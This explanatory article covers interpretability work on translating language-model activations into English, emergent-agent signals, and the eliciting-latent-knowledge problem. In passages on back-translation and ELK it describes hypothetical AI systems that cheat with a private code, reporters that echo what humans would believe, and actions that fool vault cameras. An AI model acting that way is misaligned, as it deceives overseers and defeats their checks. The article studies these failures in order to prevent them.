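# Translating between natural language and the internal representations of AI models

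## What translating between English and activations means

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more text. In between, they compute with long lists of numbers called activations, which carry the information the model has computed about the text so far and will need to choose the next word. The model learns how to represent things with these numbers during training, without engineers choosing the scheme, and a person who prints out an activation sees a long column of unlabeled decimals.

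Translating between English and activations means either producing an English sentence that states what an activation represents, or producing an activation that represents what an English sentence states. People want this mainly for auditing models. A model's output may not mention everything that shaped it, and a developer running a safety test would like to know whether the model thought it was being tested. Anthropic's public account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes such audits as looking for things a model "knows but doesn't say". The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives high priority to identifying a system's goals, because it matters a great deal whether the system expects a war or aims to cause one.

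### From a sentence to a grid of numbers

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The unfinished sentence "Ivan told Maria that the bridge had collapsed, so she took the" has 13 tokens if each word and the comma count as one token. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020).

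At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. The vector after layer $\ell$ is therefore a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it (leaving out some rescaling steps) as

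$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and the two terms in the sum are the vectors that the two halves of layer $k$ added. The attention half moves information between positions, so information about Maria can reach the position of "she". The other half, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and often supplies facts the model learned in training.

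*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that at the first layer the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and in this example "ferry" might score highest. A translator can reveal something new in the layers between these two.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one position, so the 13 tokens in a 96-layer model give a grid of 13 × 96 = 1,248 activations. The activations at successive positions of a single layer form an activation sequence. Each activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the activation at "Maria" cannot reflect the later mention of a bridge, although the model might guess that one is coming. Different activations from the same sentence hold different information, so anyone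 who wants a translation has to choose which activations to read.

### A three-number activation

Real residual streams have hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Three are enough to show the principle. Suppose the activation at the final "the" is (3, 1, 2), and suppose that training has left this imaginary model with three concept directions: (1, 1, 0) for collapse, (1, −1, 0) for Russian names, and (0, 0, 1) for bridges. Then

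$$(3, 1, 2) = 2\cdot(1, 1, 0) + 1\cdot(1, -1, 0) + 2\cdot(0, 0, 1)$$

and the one vector carries all three concepts, at strengths 2, 1 and 2. Getting a strength back out takes a little arithmetic: multiply the activation by the direction entry by entry, add up, and divide by the direction's squared length. For collapse that is (3 + 1 + 0) / 2 = 2. For Russian names it is (3 − 1 + 0) / 2 = 1.

The first entry of the activation, 3, mixes collapse with Russian names, so it means nothing on its own. The same is true of individual entries in real models. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change all the numbers but leave the model's behavior exactly the same. There is therefore little point in asking what the 512th number stands for.

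The toy example is simpler than a real model in two ways. First, its directions are at right angles and it has no more concepts than dimensions. Real models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap and a reading along one picks up traces of others. Second, we know the toy example's directions from the start, but we have to find those of a real model.

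### Reading and writing

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls a model that turns activations into text a "reader" and one that turns text into activations a "writer". A reader might turn (3, 1, 2) into "a bridge has collapsed; the people have Russian names". A writer given this sentence has to supply details the English leaves out, such as whether the strength for collapse is 2 or 1.7. Many sentences fit one activation and many activations fit one sentence, so neither translation is simply the inverse of the other.

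The target model (the model under study) turns text into activations whenever it reads, but this is different from the writer's task. Given the description "about to name a boat", the target model produces the activation of a model that has just read those words. The writer must produce the activation of a model that is about to name a boat, which may be quite a different vector.

A writer that could turn text into activations would let people change a model's state by editing a sentence. People could also use it to test a reader by converting the reader's text back into an activation and comparing the result with the original.

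### What the model saw, what the activation carries, what the model uses

If a reader returns "a bridge has collapsed", that phrase might repeat the input, describe something present in the activation, or name something that will affect the model's next word.

A standard transformer's activations contain enough information to recover its input text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, two different prompts give different activations at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a sequence of activations by trying vocabulary tokens at each position until the resulting vector matches.

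This is mostly a drawback for an auditor, who already has the text. A verbalizer (a language model that takes an activation as input and writes text about it) can recover the text unnoticed and answer questions from it alone, a shortcut known as text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt about someone called Alice and a question about her country of origin. The verbalizer could extract the name and answer from its own knowledge, whether or not the target model had that information. Li and colleagues call information "privileged" only if one can get it by inspecting the model's internals but not by prompting the model.

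Researchers usually test what an activation carries with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activation. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable. Strictly speaking, this is a weak claim, because the activation contains the exact wording of the input, so a powerful enough decoder could work out anything that follows from that wording. This is one reason Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that will do. Even a simple probe can find properties that the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

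The toy vector shows how that can happen. Say the later layers score "ferry" by adding the strength of collapse to the strength of bridge, and never read along the Russian-names direction. The score is 2 + 2 = 4. Now subtract the Russian-names part:

$$(3, 1, 2) - 1\cdot(1, -1, 0) = (2, 2, 2)$$

Collapse is still (2 + 2 + 0) / 2 = 2, bridge is still 2, and the score is still 4. A probe on the original activation would always detect the Russian names, even though they don't affect the prediction. The additive design naturally leaves unused information like this, because what one layer adds stays in the stream until another layer deletes it.

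Researchers run the same subtraction on real models. If the output changes, the model was probably using the removed information, although the subtraction may also have damaged something nearby. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model wasn't using the information, because it may have a second copy elsewhere.

A clear real case comes from Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. Their prompts set KEY1 to one word, such as "apple", and KEY2 to another, such as "banana", with long stretches of filler after each, and then ask for KEY1. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, often gave the wrong word. On those failures, with 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. Karim and colleagues express the gap as a ratio. If $V$ is the correct word, $H$ the activation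 and $Y$ the model's choice among the candidate words, then

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A ratio near 1 means that the model's choice reflects nearly everything the activation holds about the right word, and a ratio near 0 means that almost none of it gets through. An English translation that read "KEY1 is apple" would have been true of what the activation carried and a poor guide to what the model was about to write.

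Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report messier evidence in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, took an existing probe for truth, and split the activations into many small components. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13% and 27% of answers. Removing components that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used to select the components, the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, so the components that mattered mainly to the probe also affected the model's answers.

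Models can also use information that is hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations changed the answer even where probes could barely detect the count. The middle-layer result is the bigger problem for translation, because a method that reports only what is easy to decode will miss some of what the model uses.

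Chalmers describes two families of philosophical theory that bear on which of these the activation *means*. One holds that a state represents whatever it carries information about, and the other that it represents whatever it steers later processing towards. Many theories now combine the two, but none is complete. Until one is, anyone offering a translation should at least say which kind of claim it makes.

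### What a faithful translation would need

Barez and colleagues separate plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a person, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model actually computes. To see what faithfulness asks for, pretend that the state at the final "the" is known. The model represents that Ivan told Maria of a collapsed bridge, it treats the collapse as Ivan's report, and it is about to name another way across. Each of these translations then fails:

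1. "A storm has flooded the road." This is false, and every claim has to be true of the state.
2. "English prose in the past tense." True, but it leaves out everything important.
3. "Ivan, Maria, telling, bridge, collapse." The concepts are right and the relations between them are gone: who told whom?
4. "The bridge has collapsed." This gets the attitude wrong, because it turns something reported into something believed.
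5. A string of odd symbols from which a machine could rebuild the vector perfectly. No person can understand it.

Existing verbalizers already have trouble with the first two demands. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that verbalizers' descriptions can be incomplete or hallucinated. The two demands also conflict, since a vague description is less likely to be wrong than a detailed one but leaves more out. No description can list everything a system believes, because, as Chalmers notes, a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Someone has to decide what is important, and the answer will depend on what the translation is for.

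Relations are a problem because addition ignores order. If an activation were only the sum of directions for Ivan, telling and Maria, then "Ivan told Maria" and "Maria told Ivan" would produce the same vector. Real activations do differ between the two sentences, so something in them must mark the roles. Chalmers cites work by Feng and colleagues, who decoded statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and found that the vectors for two concepts that belong together share their values in one part of the activation space. Relations matter because, in Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans".

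Identifying the right proposition doesn't establish the model's attitude toward it. The model might hold it as true, give it some probability, suppose it for the sake of argument, quote it, or plan to bring it about. Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would record both the proposition and the attitude, with entries such as a goal of winning a chess game or a judgement, at 0.8 confidence, that a certain move wins it. Some philosophers deny that language models have beliefs or goals. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a weaker standard that doesn't require a mind. By that standard, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70, and this description is useful even if the thermostat has no mind.

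Requiring a translation to be readable text may limit what it can convey. Barez and colleagues allow that a model may consistently use concepts that have no natural human description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar worry about "unverbalizable" information. If such content exists, the best English description of it will be long or approximate, or there will be none.

### The missing parallel corpus

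Translation software for human languages learns mostly from parallel corpora, which are large collections of sentences paired with their translations. Running text through a model produces as many activations as anyone could want, but these come without English translations. Human annotators can't supply the translations because they can't read activations.

Chalmers compares the situation to a puzzle that the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974. Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out Karl's beliefs, desires and language from those facts. Nobody has such complete knowledge of a person, but researchers have something close to it for a language model, since they can inspect every weight and activation.

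Researchers therefore use substitutes for the correct English, and each biases the translator in its own way. Pairing an activation with the text that produced it rewards the translator for reconstructing that text (text inversion). Researchers can also instruct the model to reply with, say, "triumphant hubris" and use the instruction as the label. This assumes that the model took up the instruction, and it covers only content that someone thought to include. Board games and miniature worlds provide real ground truth because the researcher knows where every piece is, but few questions worth auditing resemble them. A second language model can also guess what the first is representing, but its guesses are plausible by construction and not necessarily correct.

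The lack of known correct descriptions of activations hurts grading as much as training. Anyone can check a verbalizer's claim about the input against the input itself, but there is no record to check when it claims that the model suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem with Claude and used indirect evidence instead. They made test prompts more realistic and looked at whether the verbalizer reported suspicion less often. It mostly did, which suggests that the reports follow something real, but doesn't show how strongly Claude suspected anything in a given case.

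## Translating the learned signals of cooperating agents

Researchers found a way to translate without a parallel corpus in one setting, cooperative games played by neural networks. Around 2016, several groups trained networks to play games in which each network could send its partner a list of numbers. Nobody chose what the numbers should mean. Training adjusted the sender and receiver together to raise their shared score. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) called these signals "neuralese" and gave an early, precise definition of when an English phrase translates one.

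The main example is a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other have to cross the same intersection without colliding. At every step, the agent driving each car receives its own view of the road, its memory from the previous step and the other car's latest message, which is a vector of 64 numbers. It outputs a value for each possible move, a new memory and a message of its own. The agents might be reporting exact coordinates at every step, or only signaling when they enter and leave the intersection. Either would prevent crashes, and people cannot tell from the raw numbers which one the agents have learned.

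### Why counting pairs goes wrong

Ordinary machine translation picks the phrase that most often accompanies the original. The same method could be tried with agents by putting people and agents in the same situations and recording what each sends. But people and agents may have different habits. In slides for a talk on the work, Andreas and colleagues show a difficult formula to which one speaker responds "not sure" and another "yes". Counting which messages occur together would make "yes" a translation of "not sure".

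They considered two other accounts of what a message means. On the semantic account, the meaning lies in the situations where a speaker would send it. On the pragmatic account, it lies in what the message gets a listener to do. (This is roughly Chalmers's distinction between what a state carries information about and what it steers.)

The two accounts can disagree. Suppose there are three shapes: a large hexagon, a small shape that also has many sides, and a large shape with few sides. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only "many" and "few". The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "many" is accurate but leaves the listener guessing which lever to pull, whereas the false translation "few" gets the listener to pull the right one every time. Andreas and colleagues chose the semantic account because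 they wanted people to form true beliefs about the agents, and a translator built only to win the game would sometimes produce false translations that lead to the right action.

### Same belief, same meaning

Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes, $x_b$ what the listener observes, and $z$ the message. A listener who knows how speakers behave can use Bayes' rule to work out what the speaker is probably seeing:

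$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a \mid x_b)}{\sum_{x'} p(z \mid x')\,p(x' \mid x_b)}$$

Nothing here requires $z$ to be a sentence. A vector and an English phrase each produce a belief about the same set of situations, so one can compare the two beliefs. Andreas and colleagues do this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

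$$D_{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \beta') = \sum_x \beta(x)\,\log\frac{\beta(x)}{\beta'(x)}$$

The measure averages the log of the ratio between the two probabilities of each situation, using the first belief as weights. It is 0 if the beliefs are identical and infinite if the second rules out a situation the first allows, so "few" is the worst possible translation of "hexagon".

A phrase may match a vector in one context but not in another, so the final score is an average over contexts:

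$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\beta(z, X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', X_b)) \mid z, z'\big]$$

The average gives most weight to situations where both messages are likely. The translation of a vector is the phrase with the lowest $q$.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The other car is approaching the intersection, inside it or past it. The listener can see nothing useful, so it starts out treating these positions as equally likely. The agent sends a certain vector eight times as often from inside the intersection as from either other position. People in the same game say "crossing" 4% of the time when approaching, 14% when inside and 2% when past. They say "ok" half the time wherever they are.

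| Position of the other car | Belief after the vector | Belief after "crossing" | Belief after "ok" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Inside | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Past | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

There is only one context, so $q$ is just the KL divergence. With natural logs, the two phrases score

$$\text{"crossing"}:\quad 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} + 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.0375$$

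$$\text{"ok"}:\quad 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{1/3} + 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{1/3} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{1/3} \approx 0.46$$

and "crossing" wins easily. Counting pairs would choose "ok", because in the situations where the agent sends this vector, people say "ok" 50% of the time and "crossing" only about 12%. Andreas and colleagues also prove a more general result. If groups of people play with different strategies and non-overlapping vocabularies, and only one group's messages match the agents' exactly, the rule always picks that group's phrases, even if they are rare.

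To use the rule on real agents, the researchers needed to know how likely each message is in each situation. They trained one small network to imitate the agents' messages and another to predict what people say, then sampled situations to approximate the sums. The translator scored every phrase on a fixed list, so it could not compose a new sentence. The lists were short: single words for colors, the 50 most frequent two-word phrases for birds, and messages that human drivers had sent more than three times.

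### A limit on the lost reward

The rule ignores what the listener does, so one might worry that agents who talk through the translator will play badly. Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on the damage in a simplified game. The speaker sends one message, the listener takes one action, and they share a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on their two observations and the action. The listener is rational, meaning that it picks the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If $q \le D$ for the translation, then

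$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward with translator}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward with a shared language}] - \sqrt{2D}$$

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which a KL divergence of $D$ limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{D/2}$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same event. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching from one belief to the other changes an action's expected reward by at most this distance. The proof first switches from the original belief to the translated one to evaluate the original listener's action. The new listener's action is at least as good under the translated belief, and the proof then switches back to evaluate that action under the original belief. After the two switches, the new listener's expected reward is at most $2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$ below the original listener's.

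In the example, translating the vector as "crossing" lowers the reward by at most 0.27. For "ok" the limit is 0.96, nearly the whole reward. Once $D$ reaches 0.5, the theorem guarantees nothing. Translating "hexagon" as "many" has a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and a listener who hears "many" may pull the wrong lever every time. The theorem doesn't cover the driving game, because that game involves many messages and actions in a row.

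### Colors, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on two reference games and a driving game. In a reference game, both players see two colors or two pictures of birds, and the speaker must tell the listener which is the target. The English for these games came from existing collections of color names and bird descriptions. For the driving game, they paid people online to play 382 games on small grid maps, using messages of one to three words, and held out 100 games for testing.

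In the main test, the listener received a translated message and chose which of two situations the speaker was in. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that *Translating Neuralese* reports.

| Game and direction | Random phrase | Counting pairs | Matching beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, agent to English | 50 | 72 | 86 |
| Colors, English to agent | 50 | 70 | 73 |
| Birds, agent to English | 50 | 57 | 75 |
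| Birds, English to agent | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Driving, agent to English | 50 | 45 | 57 |
| Driving, English to agent | 50 | 45 | 61 |

Matching beliefs did better in every comparison. In driving, though, it reached only 57%, not far above a coin flip, while agents that shared a learned language reached 85%. The English listener was also simulated, by a simple model that ignored word order and agreed with real people's judgments 83% of the time on colors and 77% on the other two games.

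The 86% for colors is higher than the 83% that the simulated listener scored on the original human messages. Andreas and colleagues conclude that the agents had found a better strategy than people use, and that translation preserved it. The score may also be higher because the translator and the simulated listener learned from the same human data.

A second test measured how well an agent drove when it shared the road with a replay of a human player and received translations of that person's messages. Average reward was 1.35 with random translations, 1.49 with counted pairs and 1.54 with matched beliefs, compared with 1.93 for two agents using their own signals. The completion rate was 67% with both counted pairs and matched beliefs. The replayed human couldn't react to the agent, so the test covered only translation from human to agent.

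These checks were possible because the simulator records where each car was when it sent a message, so anyone can compare a translation with that record. Researchers can also feed a translated message to the receiving network and see what it does. The game's score falls if the translation loses something important.

### Signals without a known dictionary

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) object that the 2017 method used parallel data, since it collected agents' messages and English from the same games. This is fair in a sense, because the shared situations linked the two languages even though nobody paired a vector with its correct translation. Levy and colleagues removed this link. They trained agents to identify photographs using six-symbol messages, then trained a translator on those messages and a separate set of English captions.

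The translations scored 6 to 9 against human captions of the same photographs on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. The translations often got the main subject right but added details, such as a mouse that wasn't in the picture. Captions are an imperfect standard because they describe the photograph, not what the agent conveyed about it. An agent might distinguish two giraffes by the camera angle, which a caption would probably leave out.

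*Neural Babel*, a 2025 post on the UniReps research workshop's blog, tested translations against a more exact answer key. A speaker network saw five objects and a subset chosen by a rule such as "red and circle". It sent a vector of 12 numbers to a listener network, which had to decide whether each object belonged to the subset. The listener was right 99.56% of the time. A third network, trained on vectors labeled with their rules, recovered the whole rule from the vector only 38% of the time.

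Some of the errors were harmless. If every red object in a small world is a circle and every circle is red, "red" and "circle" pick out the same things. Counting such answers as correct raised the score to 43%, though the 2017 definition is stricter because it requires the same belief across contexts. Many of the other errors occurred because the translator chose each word separately, which often produced nonsense. Of the 61% of outputs that were valid rules, 71% selected the right objects.

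Vectors for the same rule also differed considerably. After UniReps subtracted the average vector, their average pairwise cosine similarity was only 0.25, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The speaker may have been encoding the particular objects or how many to select, as well as the rule. The experimenters knew which rule they had used to choose the subset, but the speaker's message may not have been about that rule.

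### When there is no listener

The 2017 definition uses the belief of an ideal listener who draws every possible inference from the message, but a real listener may ignore most of it. This difference matters again now that some agents built on language models send each other internal states, as vectors, instead of text. Liu (2026) surveys eighteen such systems in *Beyond tokens*. Zhang and Emu (2026) tested whether the receivers use the content of these messages in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* With one small model, Qwen3-4B, receiving a message raised accuracy on a set of math problems by 15 points, but a message produced for a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points. A perfect English translation of the message's information about the problem would therefore account for less than half of its effect.

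Most activations inside a language model are not messages to anyone. Andreas and colleagues suggested treating any network that encodes and then decodes an input as a speaker and a listener. In a language model, the later layers could be the listener, and the text so far could be the speaker's observation, $x_a$. But Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts almost always give different activations, so an ideal listener would recover the exact prompt. The phrase that best matched the listener's belief would then be a copy of the prompt, and translation would amount to text inversion. The game agents' messages, by contrast, had random noise added, which made similar situations harder to tell apart. A more useful translation would require a different $x_a$, such as whether the model expects a test, but nobody has an independent record of that.

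An agent's plan is a private state that researchers can check later by carrying it out. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) built Somniloquy, a translator for Dreamer, a type of agent that learns a compressed internal model of its surroundings and uses it to imagine the results of its actions. Somniloquy takes a sequence of 16 imagined states and describes what the agent will do and what will happen. A hand-written program, the narrator, produced the training text by turning the simulator's records of past events into English.

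To test a translation, Barker and Leonetti had the agent carry out the plan, ran the narrator on the result, and compared the narrator's text with the translation. The two matched closely in Crafter, a simple survival game, and somewhat less well in a 3D simulation of a kitchen. Each training run in Crafter used a single fixed world, so the close match there doesn't show that the translator would work in unfamiliar surroundings.

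Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that a mismatch could come from the translator or from the agent's model of the world. If the agent imagines opening a door that is locked, the faithful translation is "I will open the door", but the test marks it wrong. A translator that had learned which doors are locked could ignore the agent's mistake, write "the door stays shut" and pass. The test rewards translations that correctly predict what happens, and these are faithful only when the agent's own predictions are right. An auditor would probably care most about the cases where the agent's predictions are wrong.

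Another experiment gives better evidence that the translations track the agent's states. Barker and Leonetti trained new policies entirely inside the agent's imagination, rewarding them when the translation of an imagined state included a goal such as going to the red key. If the translator had described the states wrongly, the policies would have learned to do something else. In the real environment, the policies reached each of the four tested goals every time.

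## Translating knowledge that nobody can check

Researchers could check translations of agents' messages and plans against a simulator's records. The most valuable translations, however, would report things that nobody has recorded, such as a danger that a model has detected and its developers have missed. Translators could still easily produce fluent English, but without records researchers would struggle to tell whether it was right.

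### The first translation

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued in 2020 that the field's central problem is translating between two sets of concepts. A computer with a perfect particle-by-particle simulation of the physical world could predict everything, including the vibrations in the air when someone says "cat", without a concept of cats. Nothing in the simulation would connect those vibrations with the particles that make up a cat. Someone who wanted to ask the computer about cats, trees or people would first have to tell it which arrangements of particles those words refer to.

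Examples of a human idea don't determine how a computer should extend them to new cases, and the right way to extend them is another human idea that needs translating. Wentworth compared this to teaching English to Korean speakers by pointing at trees and cars and saying the words, when nobody has managed to tell them in Korean that this is a language lesson. Once they understand the request "please learn this language", they can learn the rest from examples, but that first request has to come across correctly without such help.

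A critic suggested using a translator that is 95% accurate to help build one that is 99% accurate, and so on. Wentworth replied that clever use of the same data can't remove the remaining error, so each improvement needs some new source of truth. The errors can also be hard to notice. "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" and "What should I say if I want to convey this?" usually have the same answer, so a learner who confused them would look competent until the answers differed. As a fallback, the critic proposed switching the system off when something goes wrong and trying again, which works if the errors are visible and the damage is small.

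Wentworth also considered back-translation, in which one group translates English into Korean, another translates it back, and both earn a reward if the result matches the original. A reader pointed out that two AI systems could cheat at a similar game, where one has to carry out an instruction in a game world and the other has to describe what the first did. The first could write the instruction on a wall and the second could copy it down. The description would then match the instruction even though the first system never carried it out. A system that reads activations and one that writes them could, in principle, settle on a private code in the same way if they train together.

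### A language with no bilinguals

Also in 2020, Paul Christiano, who later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed a thought experiment. A language model trains on a lot of English and a lot of Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*. No text exists in both languages and nobody speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each, so it seems to have what it needs to translate between them. The problem is how to train it to give its best translation.

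Developers usually have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to earn higher ratings. A rater who knows no Klingon can judge only whether an English translation is plausible. If "qapla" means "great success" and the model writes "minor success", the rater will score it just as highly. Having two models argue in front of the rater doesn't help much. They could cite passages containing "qapla", but each passage is weak evidence, and the rater can't interpret it without knowing what the other Klingon words mean.

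Some software learns to translate from unpaired text, as Levy and colleagues' system did with agents' messages. Christiano found such methods impressive but saw no reason to think they draw on everything a model has learned. These methods also can't explain a difficult phrase or indicate uncertainty, for example by describing a word as the name of a small animal, probably something like a frog.

Christiano tentatively proposed training a second model, the helper, to explain Klingon phrases in English. A person reads an unfinished Klingon passage with the helper's explanations and predicts the next word. The text contains the correct word, so each prediction can be checked, and training adjusts the helper to make the predictions more accurate. People then use the helper to judge proposed translations, and their judgments train the translator.

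But people can make good predictions from bad explanations. If the passage lists fruit and the next word is Klingon for "pineapple", the helper can simply supply that word. The scheme therefore needs a prior, a way to score how believable an explanation is before looking at the data. This prior must favor a true glossary over a disguised copy of the Klingon model. Christiano knew of no credible way to build one and called the plan a vague hope.

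### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) developed the problem in more detail. Eliciting latent knowledge, often shortened to ELK, means getting a model to report what it knows about things that people can't observe. In the paper's example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. A model called the predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

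Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look perfect. But to predict it correctly, the predictor must have information somewhere in its internal state that the camera would stop showing the real room. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a component that uses this internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The predictor is the target model, and the reporter is a kind of verbalizer. People would train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

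To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The predictor's graph might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the person's graph has a single variable for where the diamond is. A *direct translator* computes the person's variable from the predictor's variables by searching the points for the diamond. A *human simulator*, which is much like text inversion, takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

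Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | What the footage shows | Label from a person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photo over the lens and takes the diamond | Photo with visible tape | No | No | No |
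| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | Diamond | No reliable label | No | Yes |

The two reporters get the same scores on the first three rows, so the training data don't favor either. People can't add the last row to the training data with the right label because they can't tell that it is a theft. If they labeled it anyway, they would write "yes", and the human simulator would score higher.

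Christiano and colleagues consider whether better data could separate the reporters. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the footage with what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera, and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that imitates an observer who overlooks that flaw will miss the trick. But a reporter that imitates someone patient enough to check all hundred will answer correctly. It will still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

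### Penalties and counterexamples

If the answers can't separate the two reporters, perhaps the way they compute the answers can. Training could minimize

$$L(r) + \lambda\,C(r)$$

where $L$ measures the errors of reporter $r$, $C$ is a penalty on some property of its workings, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters have the same $L$, so training favors whichever has the lower $C$. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that always favors the direct translator, and found a counterexample to each one they tried.

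**Complexity.** Penalizing complexity should favor a direct translator over a human simulator only if the translator is simpler. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the human model has a fixed size, and the definitions have no obvious limit. "Person in the room" is easy to define if the predictor represents the room as solid objects. The definition gets longer if the predictor works with molecules, and longer again with atoms or fields, until at some point simulating a human is simpler.

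**Computation.** A human simulator must reason through the person's whole graph to answer even one question, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor's graph has 10¹³ variables, even looking things up can take a lot of computation, and the human reasoning needed for the training questions may take fairly little. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones because they couldn't rule out a set of training questions hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

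**Consistency.** If two break-ins are nearly identical but tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator reports tampering only in that one, and someone comparing its answers might find the difference suspicious. (Researchers have also used consistency to look for truth in activations without labels.) The counterexample is a reporter that works out which checks people can run and gives answers that pass them. The computation this takes depends mostly on how people reason, so with a complicated enough predictor it could again take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as far from conclusive.

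The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a related suggestion to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could exploit this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state without describing it.

These counterexamples are all imagined, and they show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case that defeats it, because they want one that will work however capable models become. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%.

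They also had no formal definition of what the predictor "knows". Their informal criteria require that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably track the diamond, and that this tracking improve its predictions. A fact that an activation carries but the model never uses would not meet these criteria.

### When the feedback is perfect

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. In one of their examples, an agent reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Someone then asks it whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't record. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $o_A$ what the agent observes and $o_E$ what the evaluator observes. An honest agent gives the answer that it considers most probable, and an "evaluation simulator" gives the one that the evaluator considers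 most probable:

$$\text{honest: } \arg\max_y P_A(Y=y \mid o_A) \qquad \text{simulator: } \arg\max_y P_E(Y=y \mid o_E)$$

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, honest agents and simulators can both earn the maximum reward, so a training method that does not favor one kind over the other may produce either.

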